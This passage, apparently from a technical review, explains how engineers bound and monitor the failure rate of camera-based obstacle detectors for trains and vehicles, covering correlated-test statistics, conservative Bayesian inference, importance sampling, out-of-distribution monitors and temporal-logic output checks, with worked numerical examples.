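The $3/n$ bound assumes independent demands, and video frames are not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work with a second unknown, $\Lambda$, the probability that the software fails again given that it has just failed. If only the previous result matters, a clean test of $n$ frames gives a bound of approximately

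$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-\Lambda)}.$$

The denominator is the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would provide as much evidence. If misses last 30 frames on average, then $\Lambda = 29/30$, and three million clean frames provide only as much evidence as 100,000 independent ones.

A test with no failures gives no information about $\Lambda$, so engineers have to estimate it from other tests or assume a pessimistic value. Counting whole encounters instead of frames removes most, but not all, of the problem. If a team stages 500 encounters in one afternoon with the same light, track and three dummies, they might provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent encounters. Salako and Muhammad likewise count each decision of the monitor, rather than each camera sample, as one demand, and accept that successive decisions are at best approximately independent.

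Labelling errors can hide failures. If an annotator overlooks a grey boulder in the fog and the network does too, the test counts "no obstacle" as correct. Annotators and networks tend to find the same images difficult, and the overlap grows when developers use another network to produce draft labels. If the labels hide a fraction $h$ of the misses, a test with no recorded misses supports an upper bound of only $3/(n(1-h))$ on the miss rate, rather than $3/n$. Hiding 20% of the misses raises the bound by a quarter, and hiding 99% makes it 100 times as high. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Automated fault detection process for environment and obstacle detection* (2024) presents a way to automate the search for errors in railway sensor labels.

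For some decisions, even a careful annotator cannot observe the right answer. If a monitor triggers braking and no accident follows, nobody knows whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use the recorded data to simulate how the encounter would have continued without the intervention. The label then depends on the simulation, and their statistical method does not allow for errors in the simulation.

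Finally, the bound applies only to the network that was tested. Retraining can change the output for any image, including images the old network handled correctly. Engineers can run the new network on recorded encounters, which takes much less work than collecting new ones. But if the developers used failures in those recordings to guide the retraining, a run without failures mostly confirms that they removed those particular failures. They need to test the new network on fresh encounters to establish a new bound.

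### Matching the test to the operational profile

If the mix of situations in a test differs from the operational profile, engineers can correct the estimate by calculating a failure rate for each condition and weighting it by the profile:

$$\hat p = \sum_i q_i \,\frac{k_i}{n_i}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of operational demands that occur in condition $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of failures in $n_i$ tests under that condition. The following figures are invented.

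| Condition | Demands tested | Misses | Miss rate | Share of demands in operation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 55% | 0.055% |
| Night | 900 | 18 | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Fog | 100 | 10 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 37 | 0.37% | 100% | 1.36% |

The raw result of 0.37% is too low by a factor of almost four, because the engineers did 90% of their testing in the easiest condition.

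Reweighting cannot make up for a lack of tests. Even if the network had detected every obstacle in the 100 fog tests, its miss rate in fog could still be 3%. That would contribute $0.05 \times 0.03 = 0.0015$ to the total, more than 1,000 times the train's limit. If a situation is missing from the test, the engineers must allow for the network always failing in it. To meet the limit, all untested situations together must then make up less than about one demand in a million, or roughly one demand every 1,100 years for a single train. It is hard to see how anyone could show this for an open railway line.

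The formula also assumes that the tests within each condition are typical of it. If all the night tests took place near lit stations, the 2% is weak evidence about unlit track. Engineers can divide the conditions more finely, but each division leaves fewer tests per condition.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The $3/n$ bound leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge in a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates the prior with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior distribution for something as rare as one failure in a million. When a test produces few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the prior, so an arbitrary prior can make an unsafe system look safe.

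Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely by Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues, requires much less of the assessor. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal $\epsilon$, and a lower limit on that probability that no real system could beat. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

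After $n$ demands without failure, the confidence that $p$ is below a required bound $b$, which must be higher than $\epsilon$, is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

The formula corresponds to a sceptic who thinks the system either just meets the goal or is just worse than the required bound. Clean results distinguish between these two possibilities more slowly than between any others. Solving for the number of demands needed to reach confidence $c$ gives

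$$n \approx \frac{1}{b-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}.$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND example, with the goal that the car be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to reach 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. For the train, with a goal of $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$, the figures are about 630,000 and 4.3 million demands.

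The method needs so little testing in the favourable case because the test only has to raise confidence from 90% to 95%. Most of the evidence is in the prior, which the assessor must be able to defend. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is reasonable for a whole car but does not help much with the perception component. Given published failure rates of 2% or more, 90% confidence in a rate of about one in 100 million would need very strong evidence.

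Conservative inference loses its advantage if a failure occurs during the test. To support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles with 90% prior confidence, while Bayesian inference that starts with all rates equally likely requires 1.15 billion. Even unlimited testing without failures can't support a bound lower than the goal, because the assessor claimed no knowledge about lower rates.

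The same approach shows how much evidence carries over to a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million, and at 80%, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version. Zhao and colleagues get the same numbers for a car that moves to another city.

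Salako and Muhammad found that a conservative calculation can become optimistic if the records leave out what kind of failure occurred. Their assessor is 90% confident that the safety monitor rarely fails, but has no view on how its failures divide between false alarms and missed interventions. When the monitor raises a false alarm, a sceptic may argue that a good monitor would almost never raise one, because its rare failures would all be missed interventions. The sceptic concludes that this monitor is not a good one, and no number of later successes restores confidence. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the sceptic cannot make this argument, and a finite number of successes is enough to restore confidence. The assessor can avoid the permanent loss of confidence by justifying a minimum rate for each kind of failure, but that requires evidence about each kind.

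Salako and Muhammad report that Bishop and colleagues use conservative inference to plan a gradual release. The operator first allows only as much use as the existing evidence supports, then expands it as the system accumulates failure-free operation. This makes the evidence practical to collect, but the public bears part of the risk of collecting it.

### Robustness around each test image

Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to get more information from each labelled image. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct answer. The failure probability is then

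$$p = \sum_j q_j \lambda_j,$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that an operational input falls in cell $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the share of the cell on which the network is wrong. Engineers estimate $q_j$ from operational data and $\lambda_j$ by testing many small variations of an image. The variations need no new labels, since the correct answer is the same throughout the cell.

This connects local robustness, which does not measure how often a situation occurs, with the operational profile. It can work well for low-dimensional inputs. But a camera image has so many possible values that engineers can examine only a tiny sample of the cells, so they must again estimate a rare event from a sample. They also have to estimate the density of real images in a space with millions of dimensions. On a railway, changes in conditions such as lighting matter more than small changes in pixel values. A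 network may be stable around every daylight image in the test and still miss the same obstacle at dusk.

### Simulating rare events

A simulator can produce as many encounters as engineers can pay for, but sampling them at their natural frequencies wastes most of the effort. Importance sampling deliberately generates dangerous situations more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. If situation $s$ has probability $q(s)$ in operation and $g(s)$ in the simulation, the estimate from $N$ runs is

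$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(s_i)\,\frac{q(s_i)}{g(s_i)},$$

where $e(s_i)$ is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 involves a dark obstacle in dense fog, that the network misses one in ten of these, and that it misses nothing else. The failure probability is $10^{-6}$, and ordinary simulation needs about 100 million runs to produce 100 misses. If engineers put a dark obstacle in dense fog in half of the runs, about 2,000 runs are enough. Each miss then has a weight of $10^{-5}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-5}$, and the estimate is $100 \times 2 \times 10^{-5}/2{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, which matches the true failure probability.

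This works only if the engineers already know where the failures are. Suppose the network also misses every overturned trailer, and these make up one encounter in 10,000. The other half of the runs would contain about 0.1 trailers on average, so there is a 90% chance that the simulation includes none. The engineers would then report about $10^{-6}$ when the true figure is 100 times higher, and they could not detect the error from the results. An error in $q(s)$ also makes the estimate wrong by the same factor, so if dark obstacles in fog are five times as common as assumed, the true failure probability is five times the estimate.

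The other assumption is that the network behaves the same way on simulated and real images. Engineers can check this by recreating recorded encounters in the simulator and comparing the results. But even if none of 1,000 recreated encounters shows the network succeeding in simulation and failing in reality, the $3/n$ bound still allows such cases in up to 0.3% of encounters, which is 2,500 times the train's limit. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically depend on validated simulation models. Validating the simulator precisely enough for the train would be about as hard as the original test. Simulation is much more useful for finding failures or comparing two networks than for supporting a failure rate of one in a million.

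In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely a safety result from one environment is to hold in another. They use test data from the first environment to build a model whose probabilities are ranges rather than single values, and calculate the worst-case chance of unsafe behaviour. Then they collect data in the second environment and estimate how likely it is that the true probabilities there lie within those ranges. The result is a statement such as "with 90% probability the model still holds, and if it does, the system is safe in at least 99% of runs". Wider ranges make the model more likely to hold but lower the level of safety it can guarantee.

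Peper and colleagues tried this on two small problems, an artificial navigation task and a simulated car that uses camera images to estimate its position as it climbs a hill. The approach at least makes the doubt about transfer explicit. In principle, engineers could also use it to compare a simulator with a real line, though they would still need enough data from the line.

### The coupon-collector test

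Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test that uses the structure of the trained network. They reject simple sampling because very small error probabilities require very large samples. Their alternative comes from the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector has to buy to get every type of coupon at least once. Each type of coupon corresponds to a group of images that the network treats alike.

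1. Engineers divide all the images that the network classifies as "obstacle" into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change continuously into the other without the network's output changing on the way.
2. They draw images at random from a large database of obstacles on tracks until they have hit each of the $\ell$ classes at least once. If class $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected number of draws is
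$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \Big(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\big(1 - e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx.$$
3. If a substantial number of images fit no class, they retrain the network with more data, calculate the new classes and start again.
4. Otherwise they repeat the run many times, and find the number of draws that covers all classes with a probability close to 1.
5. They suppose that the runs have overlooked a further class $u$ of obstacles, with probability $p_u$, that the network does not recognise. They reduce the other probabilities to $(1-p_u)p_i$, recalculate the number of runs needed to hit every class including $u$, and carry out the additional runs. If no such obstacle appears, they conclude with the chosen confidence that the original classes are complete.

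Drawing at random from 100 equally likely classes, it takes about 519 draws on average to see every class at least once. If one class has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the average is at least 10,000 draws, because that class alone takes 10,000 draws on average to appear.

The same is true of the overlooked class, which undermines the claimed advantage. An obstacle image that fits none of the classes is, by definition, one on which the network reports no obstacle, so searching for the overlooked class means searching for a miss. To have a 95% chance of finding one, engineers need about $3/p_u$ independent draws, as in the simple test, which is again 2.5 million for the train's limit. The classes do not reduce the number of images needed to bound the miss rate, but they can show which parts of the network's behaviour the test images have exercised, and a class that no image hits may reveal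 a gap in the database.

Calculating the classes is also difficult. Gleirscher and colleagues build on a method by Benfenati and Marta that treats the network as a series of smooth mappings. Some of the network's operations have to be replaced with smooth approximations, so the analysis describes a slightly different network from the one on the train. Engineers can show that two images share a class by finding a path between them, but to show that the classes differ, they have to rule out every path in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. Gleirscher and colleagues don't say how many classes a trained obstacle detector has, and they leave a detailed estimate of the effort to future work.

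Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, from the same group, developed the idea further in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which gives a fuller mathematical analysis of the classes and a statistical test that yields an error probability with an upper confidence limit. They argue that engineers must take the network's internal structure into account to justify the claim that a test has covered it comprehensively. The project was mainly about aircraft, but they used the freight train as their example because the specifications and datasets for automatic taxiing, take-off and landing were insufficient.

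Even with exact classes, the result would apply only to the image database. The test assumes that the database is large and that engineers can draw independent samples from it, but images of obstacles on railway tracks are scarce. Drawing the same image twice adds no evidence, so a database of 50,000 independent images supports a bound of $6 \times 10^{-5}$ at best, which is 50 times the train's limit. If the database contains no images of overturned trailers, engineers cannot learn from the test whether the network detects them.

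## Monitoring the input and the inside of the network

Engineers rely on runtime monitors for obstacles and conditions that the tests did not cover. The monitors described here use sensor readings, the camera image, or the network's intermediate values. Each measures something that tends to accompany errors, and its usefulness depends on how strongly the two are correlated.

### Three questions about one image

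Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they check. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks whether this network is likely to be wrong on this input, whether or not the input is unusual.

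The runway detector shows why the results can differ. An aircraft 3.5 nautical miles from the runway is outside the ODD, because the approach cone ends at 3. But about a third of the images in the public training set come from outside the cone, so a network trained on all of them may find the runway easily. The ODD monitor should still raise an alarm, because the claimed failure rate does not apply at that distance.

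If the aircraft is inside the cone but its camera has become very noisy, the position readings are normal, and only a monitor that examines the image can detect the problem. The network may or may not still give correct outputs. With light artificial fog, for example, the runway detector was still right on about three-quarters of the images.

Finally, the aircraft may be in the middle of the cone on a clear day, and the network may still draw a box whose IoU with the true runway is 0.65 when the application requires 0.7. The conditions are permitted and the image is ordinary, so only an out-of-model-scope monitor could catch this error.

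Most papers use "OOD detection" for any method that looks for unusual inputs, including methods that read the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues class the latter as out-of-model-scope monitors. An unusual internal value may come from a strange image or from an error in how the network processes an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish these cases. Dario and colleagues argue that engineers should judge such monitors by whether they catch wrong answers. That is the right test for safety, but even under the new label, the methods mostly still calculate resemblance to the training data.

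### Checking the conditions and the image

An ODD monitor is usually a list of permitted ranges. For the runway detector, it raises an alarm if the distance or sideways angle is outside the cone, the descent path is not between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, roll or yaw exceeds 10 degrees either way, or pitch is outside the range from −8 to 0 degrees. Engineers can verify and certify such rules by conventional methods. But the rules cover only conditions that a sensor measures. The runway ODD also requires clear weather, but the dataset contains no weather records, so Dario and colleagues' monitor checks only the cone and raises no alarm in fog.

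Their OOD monitor calculates four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fit a beta distribution to each property over the training images and use its extreme quantiles as lower and upper limits. An image outside any limit triggers an alarm. If each limit excludes 1% of the training images, the eight limits together could reject up to 8% of them.

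In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) find that simple image statistics work well for detecting camera defects and changes in light or weather, but poorly for detecting new kinds of object. An overturned trailer on the track, for example, barely changes the brightness of the picture.

Reconstruction error is a more ambitious check on the image. Engineers train a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress each training image into a short code with an encoder $E$ and rebuild it with a decoder $D$. The score is the difference between the image and its copy:

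$$r(x) = \|x - D(E(x))\|^2.$$

The autoencoder has learned to reconstruct only images like those in the training set, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image. But a distant boulder may occupy only 400 pixels of a two-megapixel image, or 0.02%, so even a badly reconstructed boulder adds little to the total error. Ferreira and colleagues add that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features. An image that is hard for the autoencoder may therefore be easy for the obstacle detector, and vice versa.

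### Scores from the network's outputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw output $z_k$, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the largest $p_k$, called the maximum softmax score, is below a threshold. This score is the baseline for most later work, but it is well known that it can be high even for inputs unlike the training data. In a 2023 tutorial, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The maximum softmax score was between 0.95 and 1 for about 4,000 of them.

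One reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between the raw outputs. Suppose an obstacle classifier gives outputs of 10 and 2 for one image, and 2 and −6 for another. The largest softmax score is 0.9997 both times, although the network responded much more strongly to the first image. The energy score retains this information:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The first image has an energy of about −10 and the second about −2. A higher energy means a weaker overall response, so a threshold between the two would raise an alarm on the second image only. This helps if unfamiliar images produce weak responses, which ordinary training does not ensure.

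### Distance from the training data

Other monitors use the values in an earlier layer, which form a long list of numbers $h(x)$ called a feature vector. Images that the network treats as similar usually have feature vectors that are close together. A nearest-neighbour monitor stores the feature vectors of the training images and measures the distance from the new vector to the $k$-th closest of them:

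$$d_k(x) = \|h(x) - h(x_{(k)})\|.$$

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored vectors with a summary, namely the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix matters because neurons are often correlated. For example, two neurons might each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, and each value is only two standard deviations out, so a monitor that checked each neuron separately would accept both points. But $M$ is 4.2 for the first point and 80 for the second, because the second has one neuron high while the other is low.

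How well a monitor works depends heavily on which layer it uses. Ferreira and colleagues report that different layers work best on different datasets, and that there are no agreed guidelines for choosing one. Recent results on object detection suggest that the last layers, which developers often try first, can be a poor choice.

### Boxes and activation patterns

Box abstraction comes from research on program verification. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes how to build and use a monitor based on it.

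1. They run the trained network on its training images and record the neuron values in a chosen layer, keeping only images that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each class, they find the minimum and maximum value of each neuron. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron.
3. In operation, the monitor looks up the box for the class that the network has just predicted. It raises an alarm if any neuron is outside its range.

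Henzinger and colleagues give an example with two neurons and nine training inputs. Here the two classes are renamed "obstacle" and "no obstacle".

| Class | Recorded neuron values | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30 to 0.52, 0.45 to 0.51 |
| No obstacle | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04, 0.27 to 0.39 |

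If a new image produces the values (0.45, 0.49) and the network outputs "obstacle", both values are in range and the monitor raises no alarm. If the values are (0.45, 0.60) with the same output, the monitor raises an alarm because the second value is above 0.51. A grey boulder on the track might produce values similar to those for gravel, such as (0.02, 0.30), and lead the network to output "no obstacle". Both values are inside the "no obstacle" box, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the network has made a dangerous error.

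Engineers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, but larger boxes also let more errors through. On handwritten digits, with five known and five unknown classes, Henzinger and colleagues removed all false alarms by enlarging the boxes by 9%.

A single box may also enclose a lot of empty space. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) adds separate boxes for training inputs that the network got wrong. In its worked example, one class has two clusters of correct decisions. The first neuron's value is between 0.08 and 0.22 in one cluster and between 0.69 and 0.79 in the other. For the wrong decisions it is between 0.29 and 0.39, so one box around all the correct decisions would have included the wrong ones too.

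An activation-pattern monitor records only whether each neuron is active, which usually means above zero. Each image then produces a binary word $b(x)$, with $b_i = 1$ if neuron $i$ is active and 0 otherwise. Engineers store the set $W$ of words from the training data, either for all classes together or for each class separately. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the new word differs from every stored word in more than $\kappa$ positions:

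$$\min_{w \in W} \mathrm{Hamming}(b(x), w) > \kappa.$$

In the two-neuron example, the obstacle images all produce the word 11. With $\kappa = 0$, the values (0.45, 0.60) also produce 11, so this monitor accepts an input that the box monitor rejected. The pattern monitor is better at detecting unusual combinations. Suppose two neurons were each active on some training images but never on the same one. A single box would include the case where both are active, while the pattern monitor would raise an alarm. Raising the tolerance $\kappa$ quickly weakens this advantage. With 40 neurons and $\kappa = 2$, each stored word makes the monitor accept 821 words.

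### What these monitors guarantee

Henzinger and colleagues prove two guarantees for box monitors. First, the monitor never raises an alarm on an input used to build it, which is also true of activation-pattern monitors. Second, if the boxes contain every value that inputs of the known classes can produce, then every alarm is justified, meaning that the input does not belong to the class the network predicted.

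No finite set of images can establish the condition in the second guarantee, so engineers can at most check it on fresh images. If none of 3,000 independent fresh images falls outside the boxes, the $3/n$ bound gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the share of images from the same source that would.

Both results concern false alarms, and neither bounds the number of undetected errors. Henzinger and colleagues state that a point inside a box may belong to a different class. The absence of an alarm means only that the neuron values are within the recorded ranges.

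A box monitor can, however, support a proof about part of the network. In the method Cheng and colleagues describe, a verification tool tries to prove that no combination of values inside the box leads the remaining layers to an unsafe output. This is much easier than analysing the whole network. For the runway detector, the property might be that the network never places the runway outside the image. The proof applies as long as the monitor raises no alarm. But the proof does not cover the earlier layers, so it cannot show that the values in the box correctly represent the scene. If the earlier layers represent a boulder as gravel, the train can hit the boulder even though the later layers satisfy every proven property.

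### Why object detection is harder

Most of these methods were first developed for classifiers, where the monitor checks one output per image. An object detector may return many boxes, each of which the monitor must check separately. If it raises a false alarm on 5% of correct boxes, an image with ten correct boxes has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms are independent.

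Missed objects are a bigger problem. In training, developers label the objects they want the network to find and leave everything else as background. The network learns to ignore other objects, and the monitor can't score an object that has no box. Suppose a detector draws a box around 40% of unknown objects, and the monitor flags 90% of those boxes. The monitor then flags 36% of the unknown objects and raises no alarm for the other 64%.

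*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) showed that the standard benchmark for this task had concealed the problem. The benchmark runs a detector on images of unknown objects and measures how well the monitor separates the resulting boxes from those on known objects. In one test, a detector trained on driving scenes produced no boxes for 59% of the images, and the benchmark left those images out of the score. Some of the images of supposedly unknown objects also contained people, whom the network was trained to detect, so the benchmark counted correct detections as errors.

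Montoya and colleagues removed such images, counted how many of the labelled unknown objects the methods found, and grouped those objects by how closely they resembled the known ones. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual division in image classification, where "near" data contain new classes similar to the known ones and "far" data differ greatly in content or style. Near cases are considered harder for classifiers, but Montoya and colleagues found the opposite for detectors. On average, the methods identified about 14% of near unknown objects, because the detector at least drew boxes around them. In the most distant group, monitors based on outputs identified about 3% of the objects, and those based on internal features identified about 9%.

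These percentages do not predict how many boulders a train would miss, because the most distant group consists of everyday photographs given to a driving network, and a railway camera sees far less variety. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would also give the monitor more boxes to examine, but it would produce more false detections. Still, the results are strong evidence against relying on this kind of monitor to catch missed objects. A network that labels the whole image "obstacle" or "no obstacle" partly avoids this problem, because it always gives an answer that the monitor can score. Otherwise, engineers need an independent way to detect the object, such as a second sensor.

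Monitors have improved for the boxes that detectors do draw. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compares several methods on the standard benchmark. The table gives results for two detectors, one trained on everyday photographs and the other on driving scenes. The unknown objects come from a third dataset. AUROC is the probability that a box on a known object looks more normal to the monitor than a box on an unknown one, so 50% is chance. The undetected share is the proportion of boxes on unknown objects that cause no alarm when the threshold is set to reject 5% of boxes on known objects.

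| Method | Everyday photos: AUROC | Undetected | Driving scenes: AUROC | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 83.2% | 72.0% | 75.9% | 80.8% |
| Energy | 83.6% | 57.4% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| Mahalanobis, standard version | 58.0% | 96.9% | 88.1% | 57.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 84.7% | 60.3% | 90.1% | 42.5% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 91.5% | 44.2% | 95.1% | 24.4% |

The best method also uses a Mahalanobis distance, so its lead over the standard version comes from how Lee and colleagues apply it. They use an earlier layer because, they argue, later layers need not keep information about objects the network was not trained to recognise. They also compare each box only with boxes of similar size that match it in whether they touch the edge of the image. The monitor still accepts about a quarter of the unknown objects in driving scenes.

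Part of the measured success may also come from differences between the datasets rather than between the objects. Lee and colleagues tested this with boxes that contained only background. The monitor's score on these boxes was close to chance in most comparisons, as it should be. In one comparison it reached 73.5%, so there the monitor was partly detecting which dataset the photograph came from.

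### Setting the threshold

Every score needs a threshold. The usual method is to choose an acceptable false alarm rate $\alpha$, run the network on held-out images that it handles correctly, and set the threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of them would trigger an alarm. Lee and colleagues express this as a rank. If a higher score $S$ means a more normal input, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the held-out scores, then

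$$u = \frac{1 + |\{i : r_i \le S\}|}{n+1},$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $u$ is below $\alpha$. If 29 of 999 held-out scores are no higher than the new one, $u$ is 0.03, which triggers an alarm at $\alpha = 0.05$.

Engineers can set the threshold without examples of unknown objects, which they can't know in advance. But the procedure limits false alarms only while correctly handled inputs in operation resemble the held-out ones, and it doesn't control the share of errors that go undetected. Retraining the network changes its internal values, so engineers must rebuild the boxes or distances and set the threshold again.

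A single threshold can also produce very uneven false alarm rates. With the overall rate set at 5%, Lee and colleagues found rates from 0% to 36.6% across groups of boxes in driving scenes. Small boxes and boxes at the edge of the image had too many false alarms, while large boxes on zebras and a pizza passed without an alarm. The researchers' method, which ranks each box within its own group, narrowed the range to between 2.6% and 5.8%. The difference would matter on a train, where distant obstacles appear as small boxes and early detection is most valuable.

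The 5% false-alarm rate that researchers commonly use is also far too high for most vehicles. At 10 frames a second, a monitor that rejects 5% of good frames raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. To allow only one an hour, engineers would need a rate of about 1 in 36,000. The lowest rank is $1/(n+1)$, so they would need at least 36,000 held-out frames, and successive frames are far from independent. At that threshold, the monitor would also catch fewer errors than the benchmark figures suggest.

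Many published results are too favourable because researchers chose the layer, threshold or other settings using the same shifts on which they reported performance. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a monitor on the same 100 errors, and each version has a 60% chance of catching any given error. If their results vary independently, the best version will catch about 69 on average, purely by luck. More seriously, settings chosen to catch fog may be useless against unfamiliar objects. In the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, a monitor that divides the raw outputs by 3 before applying softmax and uses a threshold of 0.6 rejects most of the clothing pictures. They point out that clothing was their only example of unfamiliar input and that their evaluation does not follow principled data collection.

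Henzinger and colleagues also built a version of the box monitor using the test images of known classes, to simulate boxes that had stopped growing. It had no false alarms on those images, but their first guarantee already rules out false alarms on images used to build the boxes. An assessor should ask for results on shifts that were not used in any design choice. Ferreira and colleagues report that several methods with good published results did poorly when other researchers retested them, and conclude that the evidence does not yet show which methods work best.

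### Computing time

Monitors share the vehicle's computer with the network, and an alarm is useless if it comes too late for the vehicle to brake. Most of the methods above add little computation because they reuse values that the network has already calculated.

| Monitor | What it stores | Extra work in operation |
|---|---|---|
| ODD ranges | A few limits | A few comparisons |
| Image properties | Limits for each property | A few passes over the pixels |
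| Reconstruction error | A second network | Running that network on every image |
| Softmax or energy | One threshold | One sum over the classes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means and one matrix | Matrix arithmetic for each object |
| Nearest neighbour | Training feature vectors | A search through them for each object |
| Boxes | Two limits per neuron and box | Two comparisons per neuron and box |
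| Activation patterns | The set of binary words | A search for a matching or similar word |

Nearest-neighbour search can require a lot of computation and memory. With 200,000 stored vectors of 2,048 numbers each, a simple search takes about 400 million multiplications per detected object and 1.6 gigabytes of memory. Engineers can store fewer vectors or use an approximate search, but they then have to retest the modified monitor.

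On a laptop, Henzinger and colleagues' box monitor checked 10,000 small images in 2 to 6 seconds, or less than a millisecond each. On the digit images, the box monitor took 2 seconds and the activation-pattern monitor took 17. The activation-pattern monitor, which stored its patterns in a compact logical structure called a binary decision diagram, also ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. Cheng and colleagues describe a later version that stores the patterns in a plain table and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor.

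## Checking the output and acting on an alarm

Engineers can also check the perception component's output against rules that any correct output should satisfy, although a wrong output may satisfy them too. For example, a detected pedestrian should not be seven metres tall or disappear in the open, and two working sensors that face the same stretch of track should both report a boulder on it. A monitor can check these rules without knowing what is in front of the vehicle, so this is runtime verification in the strict sense.

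### A rule about disappearing pedestrians

Suppose engineers want the following rule: a pedestrian whom the system is tracking within 30 metres must not vanish for more than three frames in a row, unless something hides the pedestrian or they leave the camera's view. They can write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. For one pedestrian, the rule needs three signals:

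- $d$ is the distance in metres, which the tracker predicts even when the detector reports nothing.
- $c$ is the confidence of the detector's box at the predicted position, or 0 if there is no box.
- $v$ is the share of the predicted box that lies inside the image with no nearer object in front of it.

The rule is then

$$\mathbf{G}\big(d < 30 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}(c > 0.5 \,\lor\, v < 0.5)\big).$$

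$\mathbf{G}$ means "in every frame", and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}$ means "in this frame or at least one of the next three".

A monitor can also calculate the margin by which a recorded trace satisfies or violates the rule, called the robustness. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a software library that computes it. The robustness of $c > 0.5$ is $c - 0.5$. Negation reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller. $\mathbf{F}$ takes the largest value in its window, and $\mathbf{G}$ takes the smallest value over the whole trace. A positive result means that the trace satisfies the rule.

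In this invented trace, the pedestrian is 20 metres away and in full view, so only the confidence affects the result.

| Frame | Confidence $c$ | $c - 0.5$ | Largest value in this frame and the next three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | needs later frames |
| 7 | 0.7 | +0.2 | needs later frames |
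| 8 | 0.8 | +0.3 | needs later frames |

The smallest value in the last column is −0.1, so the trace violates the rule by 0.1. The detector lost the pedestrian for four frames, one more than the rule permits. If a parked van had hidden 80% of the pedestrian in frame 6, $v$ would have been 0.2 there, and the robustness would have been +0.3.

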